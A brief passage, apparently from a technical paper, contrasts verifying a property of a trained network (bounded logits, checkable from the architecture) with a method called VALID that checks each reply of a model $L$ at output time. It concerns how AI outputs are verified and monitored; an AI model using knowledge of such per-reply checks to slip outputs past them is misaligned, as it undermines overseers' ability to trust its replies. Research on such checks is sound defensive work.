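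A method that relies on a special property of trained networks also needs a way to verify that a given model has it. Bounded logits are easy to verify from the architecture, but they do not settle the all-prompts question. VALID avoids the problem by checking each reply instead of proving anything about the weights of $L$.
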